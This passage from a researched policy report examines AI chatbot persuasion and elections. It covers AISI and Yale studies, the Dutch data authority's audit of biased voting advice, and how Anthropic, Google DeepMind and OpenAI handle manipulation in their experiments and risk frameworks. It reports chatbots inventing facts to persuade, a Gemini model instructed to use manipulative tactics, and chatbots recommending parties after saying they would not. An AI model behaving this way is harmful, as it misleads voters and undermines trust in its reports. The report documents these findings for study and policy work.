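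Simon takes up AISI's results directly. In an opinion article, Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, calls the Levers study a landmark and accepts that chatbots persuade people. He is also a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute, which announced the study jointly with AISI, so he isn't a distant critic. His objections concern what happens outside the experiment:

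- AISI's participants were paid to talk with a chatbot, and other people may not want to.
- A persuasive message has to reach people who already have too much competing for their attention.
- People discount information from sources they dislike, and avoid it when they can.
- Deeply held political beliefs are hard to change.

The Levers paper had itself raised the problem of payment. AISI's staff also know the argument about reach, since the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues cites the December 2025 paper *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*.

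People who worry more about AI and elections start from many of the same findings. Simon takes the small effect of personalisation as confirmation that microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to individuals' data, was never as powerful as people believed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But if persuasion doesn't depend on personal data, propagandists don't need to collect any, which makes their job easier. Simon finds it unsurprising that information-dense arguments convince people. David Rand, a Cornell professor whose team published the *Nature* study, gives the same explanation for chatbots' persuasiveness in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention*. Simon calls the loss of accuracy a "wrinkle", while Şimşek treats it as one of the main dangers.

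The two sides disagree most about how long the effects last. Simon doesn't mention the Levers study's one-month results, which are the study's best evidence against his view. Other measurements of duration vary.

| Study | Time after the conversation | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Yale experiment on immigration (2025) | Five weeks | 57% |
| Levers study | One month | 36% to 42% |
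| AISI's study of expert humans, follow-up (2026) | Five to ten months | 15% |

The studies used different models, issues and populations, so the results in the table aren't points on one curve. Together, though, they suggest that the timing of a conversation matters a great deal. If a campaign talked to voters in the last month, a good part of the effect would remain on polling day, while conversations from the previous winter would have left little. Sceptics can fairly cite the long follow-up against claims that chatbots permanently change people's politics, but it is not much evidence about the final weeks of a campaign.

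### The cost of a persuaded voter

The most direct attempt to apply laboratory findings to elections is *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), an academic study from Yale funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. It divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. Most experiments, including AISI's, measure only acceptance, because the researchers ensure that participants receive the message.

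For the second step, the Yale team ran two experiments with about 10,000 people. One tested opinions on whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. Participants discussed the question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher talking about it, while a control group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. After five weeks, the effects had faded at about the same rate, to 0.21 and 0.20.

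In the other experiment, the team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements did better by 0.06 points on the five-point scale, but the two did equally well when the team counted only whether people ended up supporting the position.

The researchers then simulated a campaign, including the cost of getting people's attention, and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning. A saving of about a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign but would not by itself transform elections. The experiments measured support for policies, so a "persuaded voter" would not necessarily vote differently.

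Chen and colleagues conclude, much as Simon does, that ordinary methods are currently much easier to scale and that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial threat of persuasion to democratic societies. They expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. People who quote only the paper's dollar figures miss this conclusion. Both sides of the debate can cite the paper, one for the lower cost per voter and the other for its explanation of why nobody could yet persuade very many voters at that price.

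Their estimate also shows why the cost of producing content is a poor measure of the threat. Şimşek cites CounterCloud, a 2023 demonstration of an automated disinformation system that wrote articles under fake journalists' names and replied to people on social media for $400 a month. He takes this as a sign that anyone can now run influence operations at very little cost. But the $400 paid for producing content, and the demonstration didn't measure whether anyone read the articles or changed their mind.

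The Yale result on advertising conflicts with Rand's statement to Marketplace that his team's chatbots had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. Differences in the models and issues may explain part of the gap. Yale's comparison has the advantage of testing chatbots and real advertisements in the same experiment, but its models date from before the summer of 2025. AISI's later study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI clearly beat professional canvassers, suggests that Yale's estimate of the chatbots' effect could now be too low. Nobody appears to have repeated the cost calculation with AISI's newer results.

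### Do voters come to the chatbots?

The argument about limited reach was stronger when few people used chatbots. By 2026, 42% of American adults used them to search for information, according to a Pew survey cited by Prem and Kshirsagar, two Princeton researchers. In a survey reported by AFP, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look up election information. Prem and Kshirsagar describe an April poll as more mixed, with a majority of adults sceptical about using chatbots for political information.

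These people start the conversations themselves, so no campaign has to pay for their attention. But they are using ChatGPT or Gemini, which OpenAI and Google say they design to be politically neutral. OpenAI also bans large-scale campaign messaging for or against a candidate, and Anthropic bans automated campaign messages and personalised targeting. For someone who looks up a policy on an ordinary chatbot, AISI's most relevant result is from Luettgau and colleagues' trials, in which the difference between chatbots and a search engine was close to zero. The Levers study is more relevant to a chatbot that a campaign has built to persuade people.

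Campaigns have found a way to influence what existing chatbots say without building their own. Marketplace reports that Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that supports new candidates, has a system that tracks what chatbots say about them. One candidate for a transport board in the Denver area found that chatbots had no information about the election he was running in. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that chatbots would list the election. This was harmless, but a candidate could use the same method to give chatbots a slanted account. None of AISI's experiments tested how much such changes to a chatbot's sources affect its users' opinions.

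### How voters react to AI campaigners

If campaigns build chatbots, voters may resent being contacted by them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign with the opposite view that wanted to contact people like them. The researchers varied whether the campaign would use a human or a chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade.

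The table shows how answers changed on seven-point scales when the campaigner was a chatbot instead of a human.

| Reaction | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Feeling that the contact threatens one's freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 |
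| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation behind it | +0.55 | +0.48 |

An openly persuasive purpose also put people off, whether a human or a chatbot contacted them. The researchers had expected the penalty for a persuasive chatbot to exceed the sum of the separate penalties for using a chatbot and for trying to persuade. It didn't, and in Britain it was smaller than that sum.

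These findings only partly support Simon's argument. People disliked the chatbot and thought worse of the organisation that sent it, which fits his view that careless use of AI will erode trust in institutions. But they were as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human campaigner, and in Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot. Willingness was modest in every group, averaging 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in the United Kingdom, so the difficulty of reaching voters seems to apply to campaigning in general rather than to AI in particular.

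The experiment relied on paid recruits from Prolific, a weakness that Simon identified in AISI's work. A further weakness is that participants only read about a possible conversation, for about 20 seconds, and never had one. What people say about a future contact may not match what they do when a message arrives.

The researchers told participants that the campaigner was a chatbot, as disclosure rules increasingly require. A campaign that hid this could avoid the damage to its reputation, but the Yale team found that their chatbot moved opinions just as far whether it identified itself as human or as an AI. Disclosure rules would therefore probably not make campaign chatbots less persuasive, but they could discourage campaigns from using them.

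## The Dutch data protection authority's tests of chatbot voting advice

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP), which enforces privacy law, tested the answers that ordinary chatbots give voters who ask which party to vote for. It published the results on 21 October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election, and on the same day told the public not to use chatbots for voting advice. By contrast, AISI, which has no regulatory powers, mostly leaves it to others to act on its findings.

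The AP gave chatbots sample voter profiles and checked whether the chatbots matched each one to a suitable party, while AISI's persuasion experiments measured how far people's opinions moved after a conversation. A chatbot can recommend the wrong party to someone who ignores the advice, and it can change someone's mind with accurate arguments, so neither result implies the other.

### The October 2025 test

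Descriptions of the method come from Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, an article for the broadcaster Euronews, and from the press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The authority:

1. chose four well-known chatbots: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral;
2. prepared 200 typical voter profiles for each party in the Dutch parliament;
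3. gave the chatbots these profiles and asked them for voting advice;
4. compared the results with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting tools.

The two tools ask people about 30 questions on political issues and show which parties are closest to their answers. Their makers work from party positions and manifestos, and outsiders can check how the tools match people with parties.

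The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, which the AP did not name in its press release, the share was above 80%. The chatbots chose the other parties first much less often, with one exception.

| Party | How often chatbots put it first |
|---|---|
| PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA | More than 56% of cases |
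| JA21 (right-wing) | Surprisingly often |
| D66 (social-liberal), SP (socialist), VVD (conservative-liberal), PvdD (animal rights) | Much less often |
| BBB (farmers), CDA (Christian democratic), SGP (orthodox Protestant), DENK (minority rights) | Almost never |

The AP used the same number of profiles for every party. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026), a commentary for Tech Policy Press, lists the number of parties as 15. If the chatbots had matched every profile to its party, the two favoured parties would have come first in about 13% of cases, but they came first roughly four times that often. The parties in the bottom row almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

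Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, told Euronews that one party on each side of the political spectrum had "sucked up all the votes." He offered two explanations. The first was that a language model predicts likely text, so a well-known party on the right side of the spectrum looks like a safe choice. The second was that the model may not distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. JA21 doesn't quite fit the first explanation, since it is a young party with comparatively little media coverage. The AP tested only the chatbots' answers, and van der Burgt acknowledged that nobody outside the companies can work out the reasons for them.

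### Weaknesses in the method

The search found no published objection to the method from companies, parties or researchers, but there are reasonable ones to make.

The most important limitation is that real voters, unlike the AP's profiles, are not spread evenly across 15 parties. According to Euronews, forecasts had the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA winning the most seats. A chatbot that favours those two parties would therefore be wrong less often with real voters than with the AP's profiles, so the 56% figure doesn't mean that more than half of users would get bad advice. The chatbots' failure to recognise the smaller parties' profiles was still an error, however many such voters there are.

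The published figures also count only each chatbot's first choice, so a chatbot that ranked the best match second would look as bad as one that left it out. StemWijzer and Kieskompas, by contrast, show how a voter's answers compare with the positions of many parties. The AP said that these two tools don't give voting advice, so it was comparing the chatbots with tools that do a slightly different job.

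The profiles in the AP's test were tidier than real questions. Erikson writes that chatbots often ask about a user's views before they advise, which could improve the match between the advice and those views. She also found that they suggested candidates after she had told them very little, which could make the match worse. The AP's test does not show which effect is larger.

These problems are too small to explain the gap between 56% and 13%, so the finding that the chatbots heavily favoured two parties still holds. But they make the 56% figure a poor estimate of how many voters chatbots misled.

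### The warning and the powers behind it

Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, said that voters might unknowingly be advised to support a party that did not suit them best, and that this put the fairness of elections at risk. "We therefore warn against using AI chatbots for voting advice," she said, because how they work is not clear or verifiable. She also called on chatbot companies to prevent this use. Van der Burgt suggested that chatbots should refuse such requests, as they do when asked how to make an improvised weapon.

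Verdier warned against using chatbots for voting advice because outsiders can't check how they work, so a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily satisfy the AP. But the AP accepted that chatbots can make election information more accessible, and described them as not *currently* suitable as voting aids.

The AP ran the test as the coordinating supervisor for AI and algorithms, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), an interior ministry briefing note. It did not base the warning on its powers under privacy law. In a paper on the Dutch Senate's website, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) describes the supervisor's role as mapping the overall risks of AI and improving cooperation between regulators, with special attention to preventing manipulation and deception. The AP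 publishes a report on AI risks every six months to inform people and put problems on the agenda, according to a summary by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025). It published the October test as a special edition of that report.

This role lets the AP investigate and warn but not order a company to change its chatbot. The AP argued that AI systems that give voting advice should meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and consistency. The EU has since postponed those requirements.

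The AP has more authority over political advertising than over chatbots, for which it could only issue a general warning and appeal to the companies. Before the municipal elections of March 2026, it sent warning letters to parties whose online advertisements broke the EU's advertising rules, according to *Reactie op adviezen aan BZK over de gemeenteraadsverkiezing op 18 maart 2026* (2026), the interior ministry's (Ministerie van BZK) reply to outside recommendations.

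Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority issued a report examining risks of using AI chatbots* (2025), an entry in a policy tracker, lists the October report under "Quality of Service requirement", although the AP had not imposed any requirements.

### The municipal elections of March 2026

The AP repeated the exercise before the municipal elections on 18 March 2026. According to Erikson, it found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. She gives no figures, and attributes the gap to how little information chatbots have about local parties. The lower rate does not prove that the advice was wrong, since that depends on how many of the profiles best fitted local parties. But her explanation is plausible, because local races get less media coverage and local parties often publish less detailed programmes.

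More recently, individuals had also started to build voting websites on commercial language models. One site, keus.nl, used Anthropic's Claude. Local media reported that AI voting aids in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen gave incorrect information, and the ministry's briefing note mentions sites that listed nonexistent parties or asked about matters outside a council's powers. The owner of keus.nl took it offline, calling it an interesting experiment with too many flaws. The press coverage is a more likely reason for the closure than the AP's warning four months earlier.

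These reports led Bikker, an MP for the Christian party ChristenUnie, to put questions to Heerma, the interior minister. In their written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), Heerma answered that no Dutch body had the authority to intervene against unreliable or opaque AI voting aids. He explained that the government had always stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral in elections, but that he was now considering whether it should have a role.

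Heerma's advice to voters was milder than that of the AP, which had told them not to use chatbots for voting advice at all. He recommended treating a voting aid as one source among several, and also following debates, reading manifestos and talking to other people. He noted that the AP and the association of Dutch municipalities strongly advised against AI voting aids, and said he would draw attention to the aids' limitations.

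The government seems not to have known how many people were affected. Heerma told Bikker that he had no information on how often people had used the websites. After the election, the ministry commissioned a survey of 3,963 eligible voters, *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026* (Carmiggelt and van de Koppel, 2026). Voting aids were the second most used source for deciding how to vote, at 44%. The other sources in the question were manifestos, other information from parties, and debates, with no separate category for chatbots.

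### How companies, parties and researchers responded

The search found no public reply from OpenAI, Google, xAI or Mistral to the October warning, and no sign that all four had done what the AP asked. Erikson reported in July 2026 that popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, often say they can't give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. Her test was informal and did not repeat the AP's method, but she describes the behaviour Verdier had asked companies to prevent.

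The search also found no public response to the test from the two parties the chatbots favoured or from those they overlooked. Parties did complain when a website misrepresented their own local race. Newspaper headlines cited by Bikker show that parties in Gouda and Leiden objected to AI voting aids in February 2026.

Researchers mostly agreed with the AP. An article from the University of Amsterdam (2025) endorsed the result and reported a survey in which 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. In April 2026, a Danish team found that popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). This makes it less likely that the Dutch result was due to something specific to Dutch politics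 or the AP's profiles.

Some researchers disagreed about the remedy. Jianlong Zhu of Saarland University told Euronews that nobody should let ChatGPT choose a party for them, but that chatbots could help voters learn about politics. In his team's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. They may not have been better informed, but the finding matters because, as Erikson points out, conventional voting tools mainly attract educated people who already follow politics.

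Others have built chatbots with tighter limits. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched Wahl.Chat, which answers from party manifestos and tells users when a party has not addressed a question. Schimpf conceded that a determined user could still push it towards a biased answer. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a Dutch chatbot that explains terms in voting tools, using answers that researchers wrote instead of AI-generated ones.

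Erikson would let chatbots keep giving voting advice but subject them to independent audits, and she uses the AP's report as an example of how audits could work. She argues that few voters would read an audit, but journalists would report the results and companies would want to avoid the embarrassment. The AP's warning did get press coverage, including abroad, as in Free Malaysia Today's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). There is less support for her claim about embarrassment, since the companies did not respond publicly. She considers it too strict to ban chatbot voting advice outright, as Brazil's electoral court did in March 2026.

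### Use in official documents

The Dutch government cited the AP's first test as a reason for starting talks with the large chatbot providers. The ministry's briefing note links to the report and says the talks began as a result of it, while Heerma told Bikker that he had started them "partly" because of it. When the British MP John Slinger asked about the Levers study, the British minister who answered did not mention it.

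A citation search could easily miss a third document, Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 4 March. In it, Heerma wrote that "research" showed chatbots often gave distorted voting advice, and that the ministry was therefore talking to companies. He didn't say whose research, but his Dutch phrase, *vertekend stemadvies*, also appears in the headline of the AP's press release, which Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, reprinted. The letter names the AP only in passages about other matters, such as political advertising.

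| Date | Document | Use of the AP's first test | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Bentzen's briefing for the European Parliament | Evidence on chatbots and elections | Cited |
| 25 February 2026 | Interior ministry's briefing note | Reason for talks with chatbot providers | Basis of an action |
| 4 March 2026 | Heerma's letter to parliament | Reason for the talks, attributed to unnamed "research" | Basis of an action |
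| 13 March 2026 | Heerma's answers to Bikker | Part of the reason for the talks | Basis of an action |

By early March the ministry had spoken to OpenAI and Anthropic about protecting public debate and elections, but Heerma reported no commitments from either company. The AP had not tested Anthropic's chatbot in October. The ministry had also met Google, but the letter describes that meeting as being about Google's platforms. The letter mentions no talks with xAI or Mistral.

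The second test appears less in the policy record. The AP was due to give Heerma the report during a visit on 12 March. Parliament received his answers to Bikker the next day, but they cover only the first test. Officials had drafted them by 25 February. Heerma promised to use his evaluation of the municipal elections to tell parliament more about the government's possible role, and the documents searched contain no decision to take one on.

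## AI developers' persuasion studies and risk frameworks

The Dutch interior minister reported no commitments from his ministry's talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the EU's Code lets developers choose their own thresholds for manipulation. How persuasive a chatbot may become therefore depends heavily on what its developer chooses to measure and on the developer's risk framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published experiments on how far their own models influence people.

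### Anthropic's measurements in 2024

In April 2024, more than a year before the Levers preprint, Anthropic released *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for and a claim against each. A participant rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated the claim again. People wrote some of the arguments, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer, and five Claude models wrote the rest under four sets of instructions. The study had 3,832 participants, but only three people read each argument.

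Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same size class. Human-written arguments scored highest, but Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, did about as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. As a control, participants read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. This is a weaker check than AISI's control groups, because a participant who wanted to please the researchers might have changed a rating on a topic like AI companions but not on a plain fact.

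Anthropic described the improvement as a scaling trend, in which larger and more capable models persuade better. But each generation of Claude probably differed from the last in its training as well as its size, so the study cannot separate their effects. Two months later, the academic study *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) found that increasing model size further would make static messages only slightly more persuasive. AISI later concluded that post-training matters more than scale, which would reconcile these results if the newer Claude models were more persuasive because of better post-training.

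The two studies also had different results on lying. The most persuasive of Anthropic's four instructions allowed the model to make up facts and sources, but AISI's model did not become more persuasive when told to invent facts. Anthropic's participants read one short text and could not question it, which may have made invented evidence more useful. Both teams found that evidence worked better than rhetoric, and that it did not have to be true to persuade people.

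Anthropic listed many limits of its study, including its English-language arguments, American topics and lack of follow-up to see whether changes in opinion lasted. It released its data and published a policy memo with the study, evidently to reach officials as well as researchers.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

The larger developer study is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026). It reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). The paper treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

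Each participant took part in one of three areas. In public policy, the model argued for or against a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with an annual cash payment. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements.

The researchers assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

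- a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics;
- a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation;
- no chatbot, only a set of cards with one-sided arguments.

Conversations lasted at least five turns. Participants stated an opinion or preference before and after the conversation, then had chances to act on it, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The petitions, non-profits and investments were fictitious, and participants learned this afterwards. AISI's later petition study used a real petition.

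| Area | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots did better | Both got more people to sign a petition; no clear effect on donations |
| Finance | Both chatbots did better, and the one told to manipulate did best at strengthening existing views | Both got more people to invest their bonus; no clear effect on asking for financial advice |
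| Health | The chatbot told to manipulate reversed more preferences; the other was worse than the cards at strengthening them | No clear effect |

Results from one country did not carry over well to another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants responded differently from British or American ones. AISI's main experiments used British adults, which is a reason for caution when officials elsewhere cite them.

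Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and turning people against an out-group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot, yet the two were about equally effective at changing beliefs about policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change and attacks on an out-group with more, though these are only correlations.

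A developer that counts manipulative tactics learns little about how much a chatbot changes minds, and may also miss the behaviour that worried AISI most. The researchers' definition of manipulation covers misrepresented information, but their eight tactics do not include factual errors. A chatbot that gave someone many dubious statistics, as the most persuasive ones in the Levers study did, could score as barely manipulative.

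The results can't be compared with AISI's in points, because Akbulut and colleagues report odds of an outcome relative to people who had read one-sided cards, while AISI's control groups had no persuasive material. Google DeepMind's comparison sets a higher bar for the chatbot and is closer to AISI's test of conversation against static messages. It also depends on the cards' persuasiveness, which was unusually high for the health cards.

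The company's public summary is less careful than the paper. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the method the first validated toolkit for measuring such manipulation "in the real world", then notes that the experiments took place in a controlled setting and don't necessarily predict real behaviour. She reports that the models were most manipulative when told to be, but leaves out that this often made no difference to the outcome.

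### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's risk framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each of the four categories from low to critical. A model would have reached the critical level for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

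Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped the category. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI gave two main reasons for leaving persuasion out:

- The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".
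- Many of the challenges need solutions from society as a whole, such as standards and state laws on recording where AI-generated content came from.

OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that the company would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It did not specify which of these criteria persuasion fails. AISI's later research makes it hard to argue that persuasion can't be measured. The fading effects support leaving persuasion out under the last criterion, because a change of opinion that mostly disappears within months can usually be remedied, although the result of an election held in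 the meantime might not be. None of the persuasion studies comes close to showing harm as severe as OpenAI requires.

The argument that persuasion needs a response from society is weaker, because records of where content came from have the same gap here as in Senator Warner's requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that such a response is needed but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also reports a response from o3, one of OpenAI's own models, that called the company's argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a research category. OpenAI uses that label for risks that don't meet all the tests but need further work. It put nuclear and radiological threats in that category and committed to developing better measurements and sharing summaries of the findings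 where feasible. OpenAI said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, but did not make those commitments for persuasion.

Others gave OpenAI credit for publishing the revision at all. Fortune (2025) reported both praise for the revision's clearer categories and criticism of its change on persuasion. The policy researcher Shyam Krishna saw that change as a sign that OpenAI was shifting its approach.

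OpenAI dropped its persuasion category weeks after releasing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which AISI's Levers study later found to be the most persuasive model it tested. The preprint came out three months after OpenAI's decision, so OpenAI could not have cited it, and there is no public evidence that the company had seen the results.

### Harmful manipulation returns in another document

OpenAI's own safety framework no longer includes persuasion among its risks, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was online by May 2026, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and the three other risks that the EU's Code obliges developers to assess. Its headings also use the Code's term "systemic risk". The most likely explanation is that OpenAI brought manipulation back because a regulator asked for it.

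That framework may soon change for other reasons. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising it after a new model, Astra, came close to the critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version as the one the company applied. The search found no later version, so it is unknown whether the rewrite will restore persuasion.

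### Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. A critical capability level is the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a spokesperson saying that the company had built a new set of tests for the capability. The methods in Akbulut and colleagues' paper came from the same programme, and Google DeepMind had already used them to assess Gemini 3 Pro.

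The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1. It appeared on 17 April 2026 and was the only update without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. A model reaches the framework's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions, and if this would probably add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind would then have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public.

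Google DeepMind calls the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it gives no figure for "substantially". In version 3.1 it introduced lower warning levels for risks that are significant but not severe. These apply to weapons and to AI research and misalignment, but not to manipulation. A chatbot that slightly influenced millions of people might therefore never reach any of these levels, unless the company judged the combined harm severe.

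Google DeepMind also recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because it believes that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself. OpenAI used a similar belief about society's role to justify leaving persuasion out of its framework altogether. The companies agree more about the nature of the risk than their frameworks make it appear, and differ mainly on whether a document about catastrophes should cover a slow, diffuse harm.

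The timing is also consistent with a response to regulation. The final Code, which includes harmful manipulation among its compulsory risks, came out in July 2025, two months before Google DeepMind used the same term for its new level. But the Levers preprint appeared in the same month as the Code, so the dates alone don't show whether Google DeepMind was responding to the rule, the evidence or both.

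### Anthropic's usage rules

With its 2024 study, Anthropic described controls on how customers use Claude, not a limit on how persuasive Claude may become. It said persuasion could be misused, for example to spread disinformation or get people to act against their own interests. Its rules prohibited spam, political campaigning, lobbying, and passing off Claude's writing as human, and it enforced them with automated and manual checks.

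By the 2026 midterms, the reported rules banned automated campaign messages and personalised targeting, which sounds narrower than a ban on campaigning. AISI's results suggest that prohibiting automated conversation matters more than prohibiting personalisation. A more basic limit of usage rules is that they apply only to customers the company can monitor, so they don't cover the small open models that AISI trained to persuade.

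### What the companies took from AISI

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite the *Science* version of AISI's Levers study three times, for the importance of facts, for the small effect of personalisation, and as evidence that AI can out-persuade paid human persuaders and political consultants. The third citation is a mistake, because the study had no human persuaders. They probably had another paper led by Hackenburg in mind. They do not mention the Levers study's finding that accuracy fell as persuasion rose, though their definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting information.

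The framework that Google DeepMind published three weeks later does not cite the study in the text searched. It does refer to a British government paper on safety processes, so Google DeepMind was willing to use official British sources. When it introduced the manipulation level, Google DeepMind (2025) credited collaborations with experts in industry, academia and government. AISI may have been among them, but the phrase is too general to show that the framework drew on the study.

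| Document | AISI's persuasion findings |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Too early for the Levers study |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation study, March 2026 | Cited three times, once wrongly |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | None found |

The search did not cover Anthropic's current risk framework, the system cards that companies publish with new models, or the companies' full election policies. Any of these could cite AISI or report that it tested a model for persuasion. The system cards are the most likely to do so, since companies use them to describe outside testing.

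### Developer studies in official documents

Google DeepMind published its experiments too late for most of the official documents that discuss persuasion to cite them. The International AI Safety Report had appeared one month earlier, and Bentzen's briefing for the European Parliament three months earlier. In the DeepMind paper, Akbulut and colleagues cite both documents as signs of public interest in manipulation, so official reports helped to justify the company's research.

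Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study came out early enough for officials to use, but the International AI Safety Report leaves it out of its table of seven influence experiments. The table does include an Anthropic experiment by Benton and colleagues, marked with an asterisk as industry research. The omission is defensible on quality grounds, because three ratings per argument is thin evidence and the table already has larger studies of static messages. The search for this report did not check reference lists for either company's persuasion study, so it is unclear whether officials elsewhere have cited them.

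Citations may be a poor measure of how company research reaches regulators. Developers that follow the EU's Code report their manipulation tests to the AI Office, and most of those reports will never be public in full. Google DeepMind's method would suit this purpose. Akbulut and colleagues discuss the AI Act's ban and explain that they measured smaller harms than the "significant harm" it requires because no ethics board would let them seriously harm participants. In such a report, a company's own study could be the main evidence on whether the company is complying.

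### Conflicts of interest and privileged access

The conflict of interest matters most in developers' own studies. A developer that tests a chatbot it sells chooses the model, the topics, the comparison group and the definition of success, and then decides whether to publish. A company can also retire a risk category in which its models have been scoring higher, as OpenAI's 2025 decision shows. That doesn't mean OpenAI acted in bad faith, and its argument about severity is reasonable, but outsiders could object only after the decision was made.

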